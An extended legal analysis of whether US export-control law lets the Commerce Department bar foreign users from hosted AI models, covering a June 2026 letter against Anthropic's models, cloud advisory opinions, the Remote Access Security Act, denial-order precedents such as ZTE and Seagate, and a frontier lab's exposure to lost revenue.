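A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and customers use it over a network. If a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarize a contract, the request goes to a server and the answer comes back, but the model stays on the server. The June 2026 order barred foreign customers from using Anthropic's models only if this kind of exchange counts as an export. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. The Commerce Department therefore never had to defend that theory in court. If a court accepted it, BIS could require licenses for much of the software that foreigners use online.

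### The letter's two authorities

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited one regulation and one statute. The regulation, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports", reexports or in-country transfers. BIS may do so if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* sets a presumption of denial for these license applications. Anthropic was therefore unlikely to restore foreign access by applying for licenses.

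Lutnick used this rule about a few countries to restrict every foreign person, including a British engineer in Anthropic's own office. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says that is-informed letters to chip companies usually concern particular customers, and it calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

The government could reasonably reply that section 744.22(b) covers the risk of diversion, and that a Russian intelligence officer can open an account in Paris as easily as in Moscow. "Specific exports" could also mean all exports of two named models. Mayer Brown also thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis. The government would still have to explain why the risk was unacceptable for every foreign customer, including those whose identities Anthropic had checked.

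Section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. ECRA does not define these terms, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to ease path to export controls on critical technologies* points out. Subsection (b)(1) directs the Secretary of Commerce to control exports of "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The Secretary may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress thus expressly approved is-informed letters for technologies that the government has identified.

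Under subsection (a) of the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the President leads a regular process with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to identify these technologies. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would slow its spread. The process must include a period for public notice and comment.

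### Questions from Congress

On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what entitled it to skip that process. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the requirement.

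The members cited section 4817(b)(2)(B) for the process, but that paragraph covers how strict a control should be. It requires the Secretary to consider which countries are already under restrictions and who might use the technology. The interagency and notice steps are in subsection (a)(2).

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review license applications, but that BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. He also said that BIS had acted on an evaluation of the risks, and that assessing models was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

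Kessler's answer is adequate for section 744.22(b), which contains no interagency step. It is less convincing for section 4817, because subsection (b)(1) covers only technology that the government has already identified through the process in subsection (a). The government could point out that BIS asked the public about possible emerging technologies in 2018 and included AI on its list. But asking about a broad field falls well short of identifying two models, or even a class of models, as essential to national security. ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act does not clearly excuse omitting notice either, because ECRA itself requires it.

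The order could survive even if the government loses the argument about section 4817, because Lutnick could rely on section 744.22(b) instead. But both provisions apply only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so the government needs to show that a customer who uses a model is receiving one of these.

### Access to the model and possession of it

Lutnick's letter used the EAR's existing definitions. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the acts the letter covered: sending or taking a model out of the United States, moving it between foreign countries or within one, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. The list does not mention use over a network.

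Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, concluded that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. An API lets a customer's own software send questions to a model. On this reading, Anthropic could have kept both models online and controlled only who received copies of them.

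Lutnick evidently intended more than that, because in the second letter, of June 26, he treated access as a form of export. He found it safe for certain partners "to access" Mythos 5 and therefore dropped the license requirement for exporting the model to them (quoted in Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic had good reason not to test the narrower reading, since he had threatened criminal penalties in the first letter.

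The government's case is easiest for employees who handle the weights. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export controls, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Even then, the government has to decide what kind of item a model is. If it is technology, it must be information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter does not name one. If it is executable software, sending it abroad is an export, but giving it to a foreign employee in San Francisco may not be, because the definition of a deemed export excludes object code.

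Customers receive neither the weights nor the source code. For them, the government needs a theory under which answers are enough.

### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS had already considered online services in three advisory opinions, which are letters explaining how the rules apply to a particular company's question.

In response to a company's question, BIS (2009) concluded that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the provider did not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the customer. For the same reason, the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. In 2026, Anthropic shut down two models because it could not check its customers' nationalities.

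In a 2011 opinion, BIS considered a cloud company whose foreign network administrators could see controlled files that customers had stored. BIS reasoned that the company was not making a deemed export because it was not the exporter of those files. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that anyone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology makes a deemed export, whether or not they are otherwise an exporter. The objection seems right. Even if it is wrong, the opinion is of limited use to an AI lab because it concerns customers' files, not the provider's own product.

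BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is closer to Anthropic's situation. A company had asked about programs that foreign customers used on an American server without downloading them. BIS replied that the user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so "there is no export of software". Latham & Watkins credits this opinion with letting the industry grow without treating every customer interaction as a possible export. Someone talking to Fable 5 likewise sends data to a server and gets processed data back.

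The government could reply that each opinion depends on its facts. The company in the 2009 opinion supplied only computing power and could not see what its customers ran, whereas Anthropic supplies the model that writes the answers. The government could also cite the 2014 opinion's qualification that "there may be export of technology in this context". BIS may also change its position, and because ECRA exempts such decisions from ordinary judicial review, a company could not have the new position struck down merely because BIS failed to explain the change.

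But BIS had not announced a change, and Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the BIS website on June 30, 2026. When BIS revised the chip controls that November, it largely kept its 2009 position. Lutnick's theory is harder to defend because BIS applied it only to Anthropic.

The 2009 opinion also describes a power that applies whether or not a service counts as an export. BIS warned that section 744.6, which restricts US persons' activities, still applied to cloud companies. A provider would need a license if it knew that its service would directly assist with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS could use this power to stop a lab from serving a known weapon maker, but not to stop it from serving a law firm in Toronto.

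### Potential access and object code

When the user is a foreign person inside the United States, such as a French student in Boston, the government must show a release of technology or source code. In the 2016 rule that introduced the current definitions, BIS explained that a release has to reveal something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the agency's statements that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not one. The student sees only the model's answers, and if even potential access to technology is not a release, using a program that hides its technology should not be one either.

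The treatment of object code leads to a similar conclusion. A software company in Boston can give the student an executable program without making a deemed export, although a skilled programmer could reconstruct some of the source code from it. Fable 5's users do not receive a copy of the program. It would be strange to require a license for letting foreigners in the United States use software remotely but not for giving them a copy.

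This argument works only inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is an ordinary export, so for the lawyer in Toronto, Anthropic would have to argue that it sent no code.

### Copying a model through its answers

The government might reply that a user can obtain many of a model's capabilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself often warned that foreign labs such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' capabilities this way. If the answers let a competitor reproduce the model's valuable capabilities, the government could argue that providing them has the same effect as releasing the technology.

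Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering. Both are laborious ways to recover something the developer did not hand over, and giving someone object code is not a deemed export just because they could reverse engineer it. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much more practical than reconstructing a large program. But the EAR define a release by what the recipient learns about technology or source code, and someone who distills a model learns how it behaves without learning how it works.

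The theory also fits ordinary customers badly, because the answers the French student receives would contribute almost nothing to a rival model. A concern about distillation would support limiting how much one customer can ask, or requiring a license for customers linked to Chinese labs, but it is a poor reason to bar every foreign person from asking even one question.

Under BIS's January 2025 control on closed weights, distillation mattered only to whether the smaller model's weights needed a license. The control did not restrict foreign customers' access to the original model.

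### Answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein suggests a more promising argument for the government, that some of a model's answers are themselves exports. An answer that explains how to build or operate controlled equipment for cyberattacks could meet the EAR's definition of technology. If an Anthropic engineer emailed the same instructions to a customer in Toronto, the company would be exporting technology, and it is hard to see why the result should differ when a model writes them.

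This argument avoids the difficulty about release, because the user reads the whole answer. It is also consistent with the 2014 opinion, in which BIS said that technology might leave the country even when software did not. A lab whose model regularly gave foreign users controlled missile designs would have little reason to assume it was safe from enforcement.

However, the argument covers only some answers. A contract summary, for example, is not necessary for making any controlled item, and information already in a published textbook is generally outside the EAR. Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not name any kind of answer or any controlled item that the answers might help to produce. Harvard Law Review adds that answers a model has not yet written are at most potential access, which BIS does not count as a release.

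To defend the whole order, the government would have to argue that only a complete ban on foreign access was safe because nobody could tell in advance which answers would be dangerous. Rozenshtein observes that this precautionary argument depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed. The argument could also justify overly broad controls. Engineers at an American missile company could reveal controlled technology in any phone call abroad, but BIS requires a license only for disclosing the technology, not for every call.

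Harvard Law Review's weakest argument for Anthropic seems to be that Fable 5 might have qualified for the EAR's exclusion for published software because it was so widely available. Published software must be available without restrictions on further dissemination. Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 but kept the weights secret, so nobody outside the company could pass on a copy.

### The breadth of the statute

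The government would also point to the breadth of ECRA. In the U.S. Code's *Additional authorities*, Congress tells the Secretary to prevent anyone from exporting or transferring controlled items without authorization, even to a foreign person already in the country. In the comment *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Loveless (2026) finds the government's case persuasive. Loveless argues that export law has always covered intangible technology, and that when foreigners might unlock dangerous capabilities, officials may sensibly stop the deemed export first and debate the technical merits later.

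That is a good argument for speed, but it assumes there was a deemed export to stop. Reddie describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of technology. The difference may not matter to a foreign intelligence service if the model helps it break into a network, but it matters a great deal to a court deciding how far ECRA extends, because Congress gave BIS power over exports, not over every way of helping a foreigner. Phillips-Robins similarly wrote that the export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products".

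The United States does regulate online services under another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President restrict foreign transactions in a declared emergency. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia cover some cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review. But IEEPA is an awkward substitute for Lutnick's letter because it does not allow controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and because Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

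### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress have spent two years trying to give BIS the power that Lutnick assumed it had in his letter. The House passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 51 votes to 0. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced their own version in December 2025, and the full House passed Lawler's bill by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill was awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee in March, according to Latham & Watkins, and was still pending on June 30, according to Mayer Brown.

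The House bill would add remote access to the activities that ECRA covers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item that is under US jurisdiction and in a different physical location from the user, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would then write regulations specifying which items and users need licenses. Because the definition is not limited to people abroad, it would cover a foreign student in Boston as well as a lawyer in Toronto.

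The bill's supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version, said that bad actors could train models on chips under US jurisdiction and that BIS "has no authority to require a license". Two weeks after Lutnick's letter, two House members introduced a separate bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to Commerce. They also argued that existing controls did not adequately address remote access to chips, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

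Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the House bill as evidence that BIS lacks authority over remote access, since the House would otherwise have had little need to vote for it. The inference is reasonable, although a judge might give it limited weight because one chamber's vote is not law, legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt, and the sponsors were thinking of chips, not conversations with a model. The bill is more persuasive alongside BIS's own opinions, since the agency and most of the House seem to have understood existing law in the same way.

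The bill could also affect training more directly than Lutnick's letter did. An engineer on a work visa in San Francisco who submits jobs to a cluster in Texas is a foreign person using controlled chips from another location. Read literally, the bill would let BIS require a license for that, although the engineer needs none today. The sponsors did not present this as their aim. A colleague with a green card could still submit the same jobs without a license.

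### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) and HSF Kramer. Legion is an American litigation technology company with staff in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform". Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

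Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under ECRA, that access to a hosted model was not a release, and that Fable and its answers were informational materials. The last argument is difficult because the protection for informational materials limits the government's powers under IEEPA, and Lutnick had relied on ECRA. Section 4817 forbids the Secretary to use interim controls on a technology if another law prohibits regulating its export, but a limit on IEEPA may not count as such a prohibition.

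Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on July 1, and Legion dropped the suit, so no court ruled on the theory behind Lutnick's letter. In the encryption lawsuits of the 1990s, by contrast, several judges ruled on the controls before the government loosened them. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

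A lab that received a similar letter could bring a better case than Legion, because the letter would bind the lab directly. ECRA would still prevent it from arguing that officials had weighed the evidence badly or acted arbitrarily. It would mainly argue that the agency had exceeded its statutory powers. Courts generally accept that claim only when the excess is clear, so they might uphold a merely debatable reading of "export". The lab's best chance would be to combine arguments from the definition of release, the cloud opinions and, if the government relied on section 4817, the missing identification process.

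The lab could also argue that closing a product within hours, with no hearing, denied it due process, though judges often allow the government to act first in a national security emergency. The First Amendment would help the lab more here than in a dispute over secret weights, because people read a model's answers, much as programmers read the source code in the encryption cases. A ban on all foreign access would also block harmless answers along with dangerous ones.

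Even if the theory is wrong, it is useful to the government until someone wins such a case. Kessler warned at the House hearing that BIS can restrict the spread of a developer's models if the developer ignores the administration's voluntary process for reviewing new models. A lab that doubts the theory must still decide whether to risk penalties while a court considers it.

### Americans who use the model

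If a court accepted all of the government's arguments, every answer a foreign person received would count as an export of the model. BIS could then require a license before the lab in Texas served anyone in Toronto or let an engineer on a work visa use its latest model to fix training code. It could impose the requirement by letter on the day of release, or earlier if foreign staff were already testing the model.

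An American engineer at the next desk could ask the model the same question without a license, because no foreign person would receive the answer and nothing would leave the country. The lab could also use the model to generate training data for its successor, as long as only US persons worked with the results. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. Anthropic may therefore be able to keep serving people in the United States if it receives another such letter.

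The training run has no foreign user. The chips adjust the weights in Texas, and US persons can start, monitor and repair the run. Even under the broadest definition of access, BIS could control which foreigners may use a model but could not stop Americans from training one.

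## Denial orders and penalties against US companies

A denial order bars a company from taking part in any exports and forbids others to help it, whereas a license requirement restricts only particular exports. In 2018, a denial order almost halted the operations of the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE within weeks. BIS can issue a temporary denial order without a hearing, and it has done so against American companies. A government that wanted to shut down a frontier lab quickly might consider a denial order the strongest tool in the EAR.

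### How BIS issues a temporary denial order

Section 766.24 of the EAR, available online in the eCFR as *Temporary denials*, sets out the procedure. BIS asks the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Enforcement, one of its own senior officials, to issue the order. BIS must show that the public interest requires an order to prevent an "imminent violation" of the export control rules or of an existing license or order. The company has no chance to respond before the Assistant Secretary decides.

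A violation may be imminent "either in time or in degree of likelihood", so BIS need not say when the company will break the rules. It can point to a past violation that was significant, deliberate, covert or likely to happen again, but a technical or negligent one is not enough. The order must describe the imminent violation and explain why BIS did not hold a hearing, and BIS publishes the order in the Federal Register.

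An order lasts up to 180 days. BIS can ask for any number of renewals, each for up to 180 days, or up to a year if the company appears to keep breaking the rules. The company can oppose a renewal and ask for a hearing, which is usually limited to oral argument before the same Assistant Secretary.

The company can also appeal to an administrative law judge at any time. The judge sends a recommendation to the Under Secretary, who heads BIS, within ten working days, and the Under Secretary decides within another five. An appeal therefore takes about three weeks, and the order stays in force during that time. The Under Secretary may uphold the order only if there is reason to believe it is needed to prevent an imminent violation.

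Congress gave Commerce the power to issue denial orders in ECRA's enforcement section, which follows the section titled *Penalties* in the U.S. Code. The enforcement section lets the Secretary use these orders for items "subject to controls" under ECRA. A lab could argue from this wording that an order must concern the movement of controlled items and cannot regulate the rest of its business.

### What the standard order forbids

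The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the same wording in most denial orders, temporary or not. Under the standard terms in its *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, the company may not "participate in any way in any transaction" involving an item exported or to be exported from the United States, "or in any other activity subject to the EAR". Examples include buying, using, storing and financing such items, and benefiting from a transaction in them.

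The order also bars everyone else from exporting, reexporting or transferring "to or on behalf of the denied person any item subject to the EAR". Other companies may not finance the denied person's purchase of exported items, buy such items from it, or install, repair or test the ones it has.

A denial order is much broader than an ordinary license requirement because it applies to every destination and to EAR99 items, which can usually go to most countries without a license. A lab that emailed unpublished training code to a colleague in Toronto would normally need no license, but under a denial order the same email would be a violation. The lab could not avoid this by using a subsidiary, because BIS can extend an order to related companies. To send the code legally, the lab would need special permission from BIS.

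In a rule reprinted as *Export administration regulations*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also warned that denial orders restrict "some transfers within a single country", including the United States. One such restriction in the standard terms bars anyone from obtaining an item from the denied company in the United States if they know, or have reason to know, that it will be exported. The terms do not mention ordinary domestic sales.

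### Fines, prison and loss of export privileges

A temporary denial order is meant to prevent a violation. ECRA provides separate penalties for violations that have already happened.

| Penalty | Maximum | What the government must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | $374,474 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more | Offer the company a formal agency hearing |
| Ban on exporting, as a civil penalty | No limit stated in ECRA | Offer the company a formal agency hearing |
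| Criminal fine | $1 million per violation | Convict the company or person of a willful violation |
| Prison, for individuals | 20 years | Convict the person of a willful violation |
| Ban on exporting after a conviction | 10 years | Convict the company or person |

ECRA sets the basic civil fine at $300,000, and the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* gives the current figure. The government made no inflation adjustment for 2026, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

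A convicted company must also forfeit the gross proceeds of the violation and any property used to commit it. If a court convicted a lab of illegally serving foreign users, prosecutors might seek forfeiture of the servers that ran the model, and the lab may also use those servers for training. This is one of the few ways export law could physically remove chips from a Texas data center. But the forfeiture would come at the end of a criminal case, probably years after the government first acted, and the Constitution prohibits forfeitures grossly out of proportion to the crime.

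David Peters, the Assistant Secretary who issues temporary denial orders, told a House subcommittee that fines for export control violations were too low to deter violators (Peters, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). A bill introduced by Congressman Keith Self would raise the maximum civil fine to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement*, 2025).

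BIS already collects large sums under current law. In fiscal year 2025, its enforcement arm generated $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties, more than twice its $87 million in funding, according to Peters. In February 2026, the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegal exports to a restricted company. Peters described this as the statutory maximum, which implies the exports were worth about $126 million.

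### ZTE

In March 2017, ZTE, a Shenzhen maker of phones and network equipment, agreed to a combined penalty of $1.19 billion for a long conspiracy to violate the US embargo on Iran, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order*. The settlement included a seven-year denial order, which BIS suspended as long as ZTE complied with the agreement.

On February 2, 2018, the government asked ZTE about employees the company claimed to have disciplined. ZTE's answer revealed that it had given false information about the discipline, according to *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS activated the denial order on April 15. It did not have to show that a new violation was imminent, because ZTE had accepted the order in advance.

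American companies could no longer supply ZTE, which relied heavily on their hardware and software. RCR Wireless reported that ZTE had stopped its major operating activities by early May. Smith (2018) wrote in *ZTE Gets a Reprieve* that the order had put the company's future in doubt.

ZTE survived because the government chose to settle. In June, ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board. Commerce lifted the order in July, after ZTE had made the deposit (Commerce Department, 2018). ZTE had already paid $892 million under the first settlement (Crowell & Moring, 2018), so the case cost it about $2.3 billion in fines and escrow, plus three months of lost business.

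The new settlement included another suspended denial order, this time for ten years. "We still retain the power to shut them down again," Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said, according to Fortune's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018).

The ZTE case shows how quickly a denial order can stop a company, but ZTE was a foreign buyer that depended on American goods. Each delivery from an American supplier to its factories in China was an export, so BIS could block them all at once. The sale of a server by a Texas company to an American lab is not an export, because the server stays in the country.

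### Three companies with one mailbox

In June 2022, BIS issued a temporary order against three American companies, Quicksilver Manufacturing, Rapid Cut and US Prototype, which shared a rental mailbox in Wilmington, North Carolina. They offered to make prototype parts for other American companies. Customers sent them technical drawings, and Chinese manufacturers made the parts.

The investigation began in February 2020, when an aerospace customer noticed a Chinese address on a shipping label and reported that Quicksilver had sent controlled satellite drawings to China without a license. Investigators later found similar exports of drawings for rocket equipment and underwater vessels, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges*. Quicksilver had signed agreements to obey export law, and customers had marked many of the files as controlled.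 BIS concluded that further violations were likely and suspended all three companies' export privileges for 180 days.

The order prohibited the companies from sending any drawing subject to the EAR to China, which undermined a business built on Chinese manufacturing. It did not close the companies or stop them from making parts in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Temporary Denial Order Issued for Illegal Export* (2022) that the order cut off their ability to export and to "receive or participate in exports from the United States". The agency warned American customers not to help the companies obtain items intended for export, but did not tell customers to stop all business with them.

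BIS renewed the order in December 2022, partly because someone in China with a Rapid Cut email address had told customers to cancel their orders and place them directly with a Chinese company. The three companies replied that this person worked for the Chinese company, which paid Rapid Cut a commission on sales.

When BIS renewed the order again in June 2023, it limited the restrictions to items on the Commerce Control List, according to the Federal Register (2023). The companies had improved their compliance and begun to disclose past violations. They were still under investigation but could again send EAR99 drawings to China.

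A similarly narrow order would have little effect on an AI lab's software. Training code and closed model weights currently appear to be EAR99, so the lab could keep sharing them with most foreign staff and offices. To put real pressure on a lab, BIS would have to use the full standard terms or add the lab's software to the control list.

### Seagate and Cadence

BIS usually treats large American companies more gently. It fines them and suspends the denial order, so they can continue exporting.

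In August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of certain foreign-made goods to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Only three companies made hard disk drives, and two of them stopped selling to Huawei. The third, Seagate, an American company with factories in Asia, announced that it would continue. Over the next 13 months it sold Huawei about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion, according to BIS's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023).

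BIS counted 429 violations and fined Seagate $300 million, which it estimated was more than twice Seagate's profit from the sales. The fine was BIS's largest of its kind, but it was less than 14 percent of the maximum, which was twice the value of the drives. According to Thompson Hine (2023), Seagate could pay $15 million a quarter, which gave it five years. Seagate also had to undergo three audits, and BIS suspended a five-year denial order for as long as the company complied. Seagate lost Huawei as a customer but continued to make drives and export them to others.

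Cadence, which makes chip design software, settled in July 2025. The Justice Department counted at least 59 times that Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary had supplied design tools to a company associated with a Chinese military university. Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140.6 million in total, according to the department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025). Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that the civil part of the settlement covered 61 violations, including more than $40 million worth of illegal exports.

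Cadence had stopped supplying the customer in September 2020, almost five years before the settlement. Cadence kept its export privileges, but could lose them if it failed to pay or to complete two audits, according to DLA Piper (2025). BIS chose not to interrupt the business of a company whose tools much of the chip industry uses, although it had the legal means to do so.

BIS might be similarly reluctant to deny export privileges to a frontier lab if it only wanted to punish a violation. If it wanted to stop the lab's work, it would intend the damage that the denial caused.

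### A denial order against the lab in Texas

The table shows how the standard terms of a temporary BIS order would probably apply to the hypothetical lab in Texas.

| Activity | Does the order forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Training a model in Texas on chips made in Taiwan | No |
| Buying more of these chips from an American seller | No |
| Renting computing power in Ohio | No |
| Borrowing money for a data center in Texas | No |
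| Serving American users in the United States | No |
| Showing unpublished training code to an engineer on a work visa | Yes, because this is a deemed export |
| Sending weights or unpublished code to the London office | Yes |
| Serving users in Toronto from Texas | Only if using a hosted model counts as an export |
| Using weights already copied to Abu Dhabi | Yes, because they are items exported from the United States |
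| Supplying chips to the lab in Abu Dhabi | Yes, for the supplier as well as the lab |

A denial order would most immediately disrupt the work of the lab's foreign staff. Under an ordinary license requirement, the lab could apply for permission for each engineer, and citizens of some countries might not need a license. A denial order would cut off everyone on a temporary visa at once, whether from China or Britain. The lab could argue that code a foreign engineer reads in Texas has not been exported "from the United States", but relying on this would be a considerable risk, since the EAR treat such a release as an export.

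Even so, the remaining staff could keep a run going, and the next model would probably be weeks or months late.

The lab's operations abroad would suffer more. The lab could not send new code or weights to its foreign offices or use the copies already there. A cloud company that offers the lab's model from a data center in Ireland would have to stop if it was running exported weights on the lab's behalf. Foreign users might lose the lab's phone app and coding tools, because letting someone abroad download a program is an export unless the program counts as published. Whether they could still use the model through a web browser would depend on the disputed theory behind the June 2026 letter.

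### Why training would remain lawful

The government might try to stop the training run itself by relying on the words "any other activity subject to the EAR". It could argue that using the chips is subject to the EAR because the chips themselves are.

But Part 734 treats items and activities separately. The activities it lists include weapons-related work by US persons and anything an order prohibits. That last category does not help the government, because it covers training only if the order already prohibits training. If using any item subject to the EAR violated a denial order, the order would forbid an American company to turn on its own computers. BIS described the 2022 order as much narrower than that.

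The government could write a non-standard denial order that expressly prohibited training, but this would be hard to reconcile with BIS's regulations, which describe a non-standard order as "narrower in scope" than the standard one. A lab could also cite ECRA, which describes the civil penalty as a ban on exporting, reexporting and in-country transfers.

Chips that have crossed the border twice are a harder case. If TSMC makes a wafer in Arizona, sends it to Taiwan for packaging and ships the finished chip to Texas, part of that chip has been exported from the United States. Read literally, the order might forbid the lab to use the chip and Nvidia to repair it. The lab could argue that the finished chip is a different item from the wafer that left Arizona. This problem doesn't arise for a chip made entirely in Taiwan, so the order could restrict chips made partly in America more.

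The order could also interfere with the supply of chips made specifically for the lab. OpenAI, for example, has been developing its own chip with Broadcom. If OpenAI were under a denial order, neither company could send a new design to Taiwan on OpenAI's behalf, and moving partly finished chips between foreign countries for OpenAI would be a forbidden reexport. Nvidia's general stock would be easier to buy, because Nvidia makes it for many customers.

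### How much income a lab would lose

Frontier labs rarely publish their revenue by country, but the available figures suggest that a large share comes from abroad:

- Anthropic said in September 2025 that almost 80 percent of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States. Americans may account for more of its revenue than of its use, because they are more likely to pay.
- The analytics company Appfigures estimated in August 2025 that Americans had provided about 38 percent of the ChatGPT mobile app's revenue, which leaves 62 percent from other countries. This excludes subscriptions bought on the web and sales to businesses.
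- Microsoft and Alphabet each earn about half their revenue outside the United States, but much of it has nothing to do with AI models.

It is therefore reasonable to guess that a frontier lab earns half its income from foreign users. The lab would lose most of that income only if serving those users counted as an export, or if it stopped serving them as a precaution.

Let *C* be the lab's cash, *S* its monthly spending, *R* its monthly revenue and *f* the share of revenue it loses. If it raises no new money and spends more than it earns, its cash lasts for:

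*C* ÷ (*S* − *R*(1 − *f*)) months

Suppose the lab has $40 billion, spends $5 billion a month and earns $4 billion. Its cash would last 40 months. If an order halved its revenue, the cash would last about 13 months. The lab could survive a single 180-day order, which would cost it about $12 billion in sales. If BIS renewed the order twice, the lab would run out of money during the third period unless it cut its spending or found new investors.

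The training run already in progress would be among the last things the lab cut. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, a 29-day run on 100,000 chips costs about $210 million. In this example, the lab would lose that much in foreign sales every three days or so. It would have good reason to finish the model, which it could still sell to Americans, and to put to use some of the chips that had been serving foreign customers. It would be more likely to postpone its next data center, which might cost tens of billions of dollars, so the lost income would restrict future training much more than current training.

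### Cloud companies, suppliers and lenders

A lab that rents its chips could lose them sooner if the cloud company became cautious. For instance, Anthropic rents large amounts of computing power from Amazon and Google. If a lab's provider cut off its access to a cluster in Texas, any training run there would stop that day, even though no law required the provider to do so.

Anyone who violates a denial order, including a cloud provider, can face the same penalties as the company named in it. BIS can also add a "related person" to the order because of ownership, affiliation or another business connection. In a temporary order, BIS can do this without advance notice, and the related person can appeal its own inclusion but cannot oppose the order's renewal. A cloud company that owns a large stake in a lab might fear for its own exports, which would be worth far more than the lab's business.

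But the provider would also have strong reasons to continue. If it stopped, it would lose one of its largest customers, might have to pay damages for breaking the contract, and could reduce the value of its own investment. Its lawyers could see that the standard terms allow domestic services. The provider would probably stop foreign hosting immediately, then perhaps pause some domestic work for a few days while it checked which chips, code and employees the order affected.

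ASML's 2022 instruction to its American staff suggests how such a pause might begin, but the new rule might have covered the work ASML paused. A cloud company would find it harder to explain why renting out chips in Texas might be an export. BIS could settle the question by confirming that domestic training was allowed. If BIS wanted the training run to stop, it could decline to answer, and the provider would have to decide how long to wait.

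Hardware suppliers would matter less in the short term, because the lab could keep using its existing chips and spares even if a nervous manufacturer stopped making repairs. Faults would accumulate, but Meta's experience with Llama 3 suggests that the lab would lose only a small fraction of its chips over several months.

Lenders would affect the lab's expansion more than its current work. The order would prohibit a bank from financing new servers for the lab in Abu Dhabi, but not a building in Texas. A general loan would be more awkward, because the bank would need assurance that none of the money would pay for exported items. Many loan agreements also let a lender withhold further money if the borrower's finances deteriorate or it breaks the law. A lab that had to borrow for each new cluster could face construction delays even if BIS had not mentioned its American data centers.

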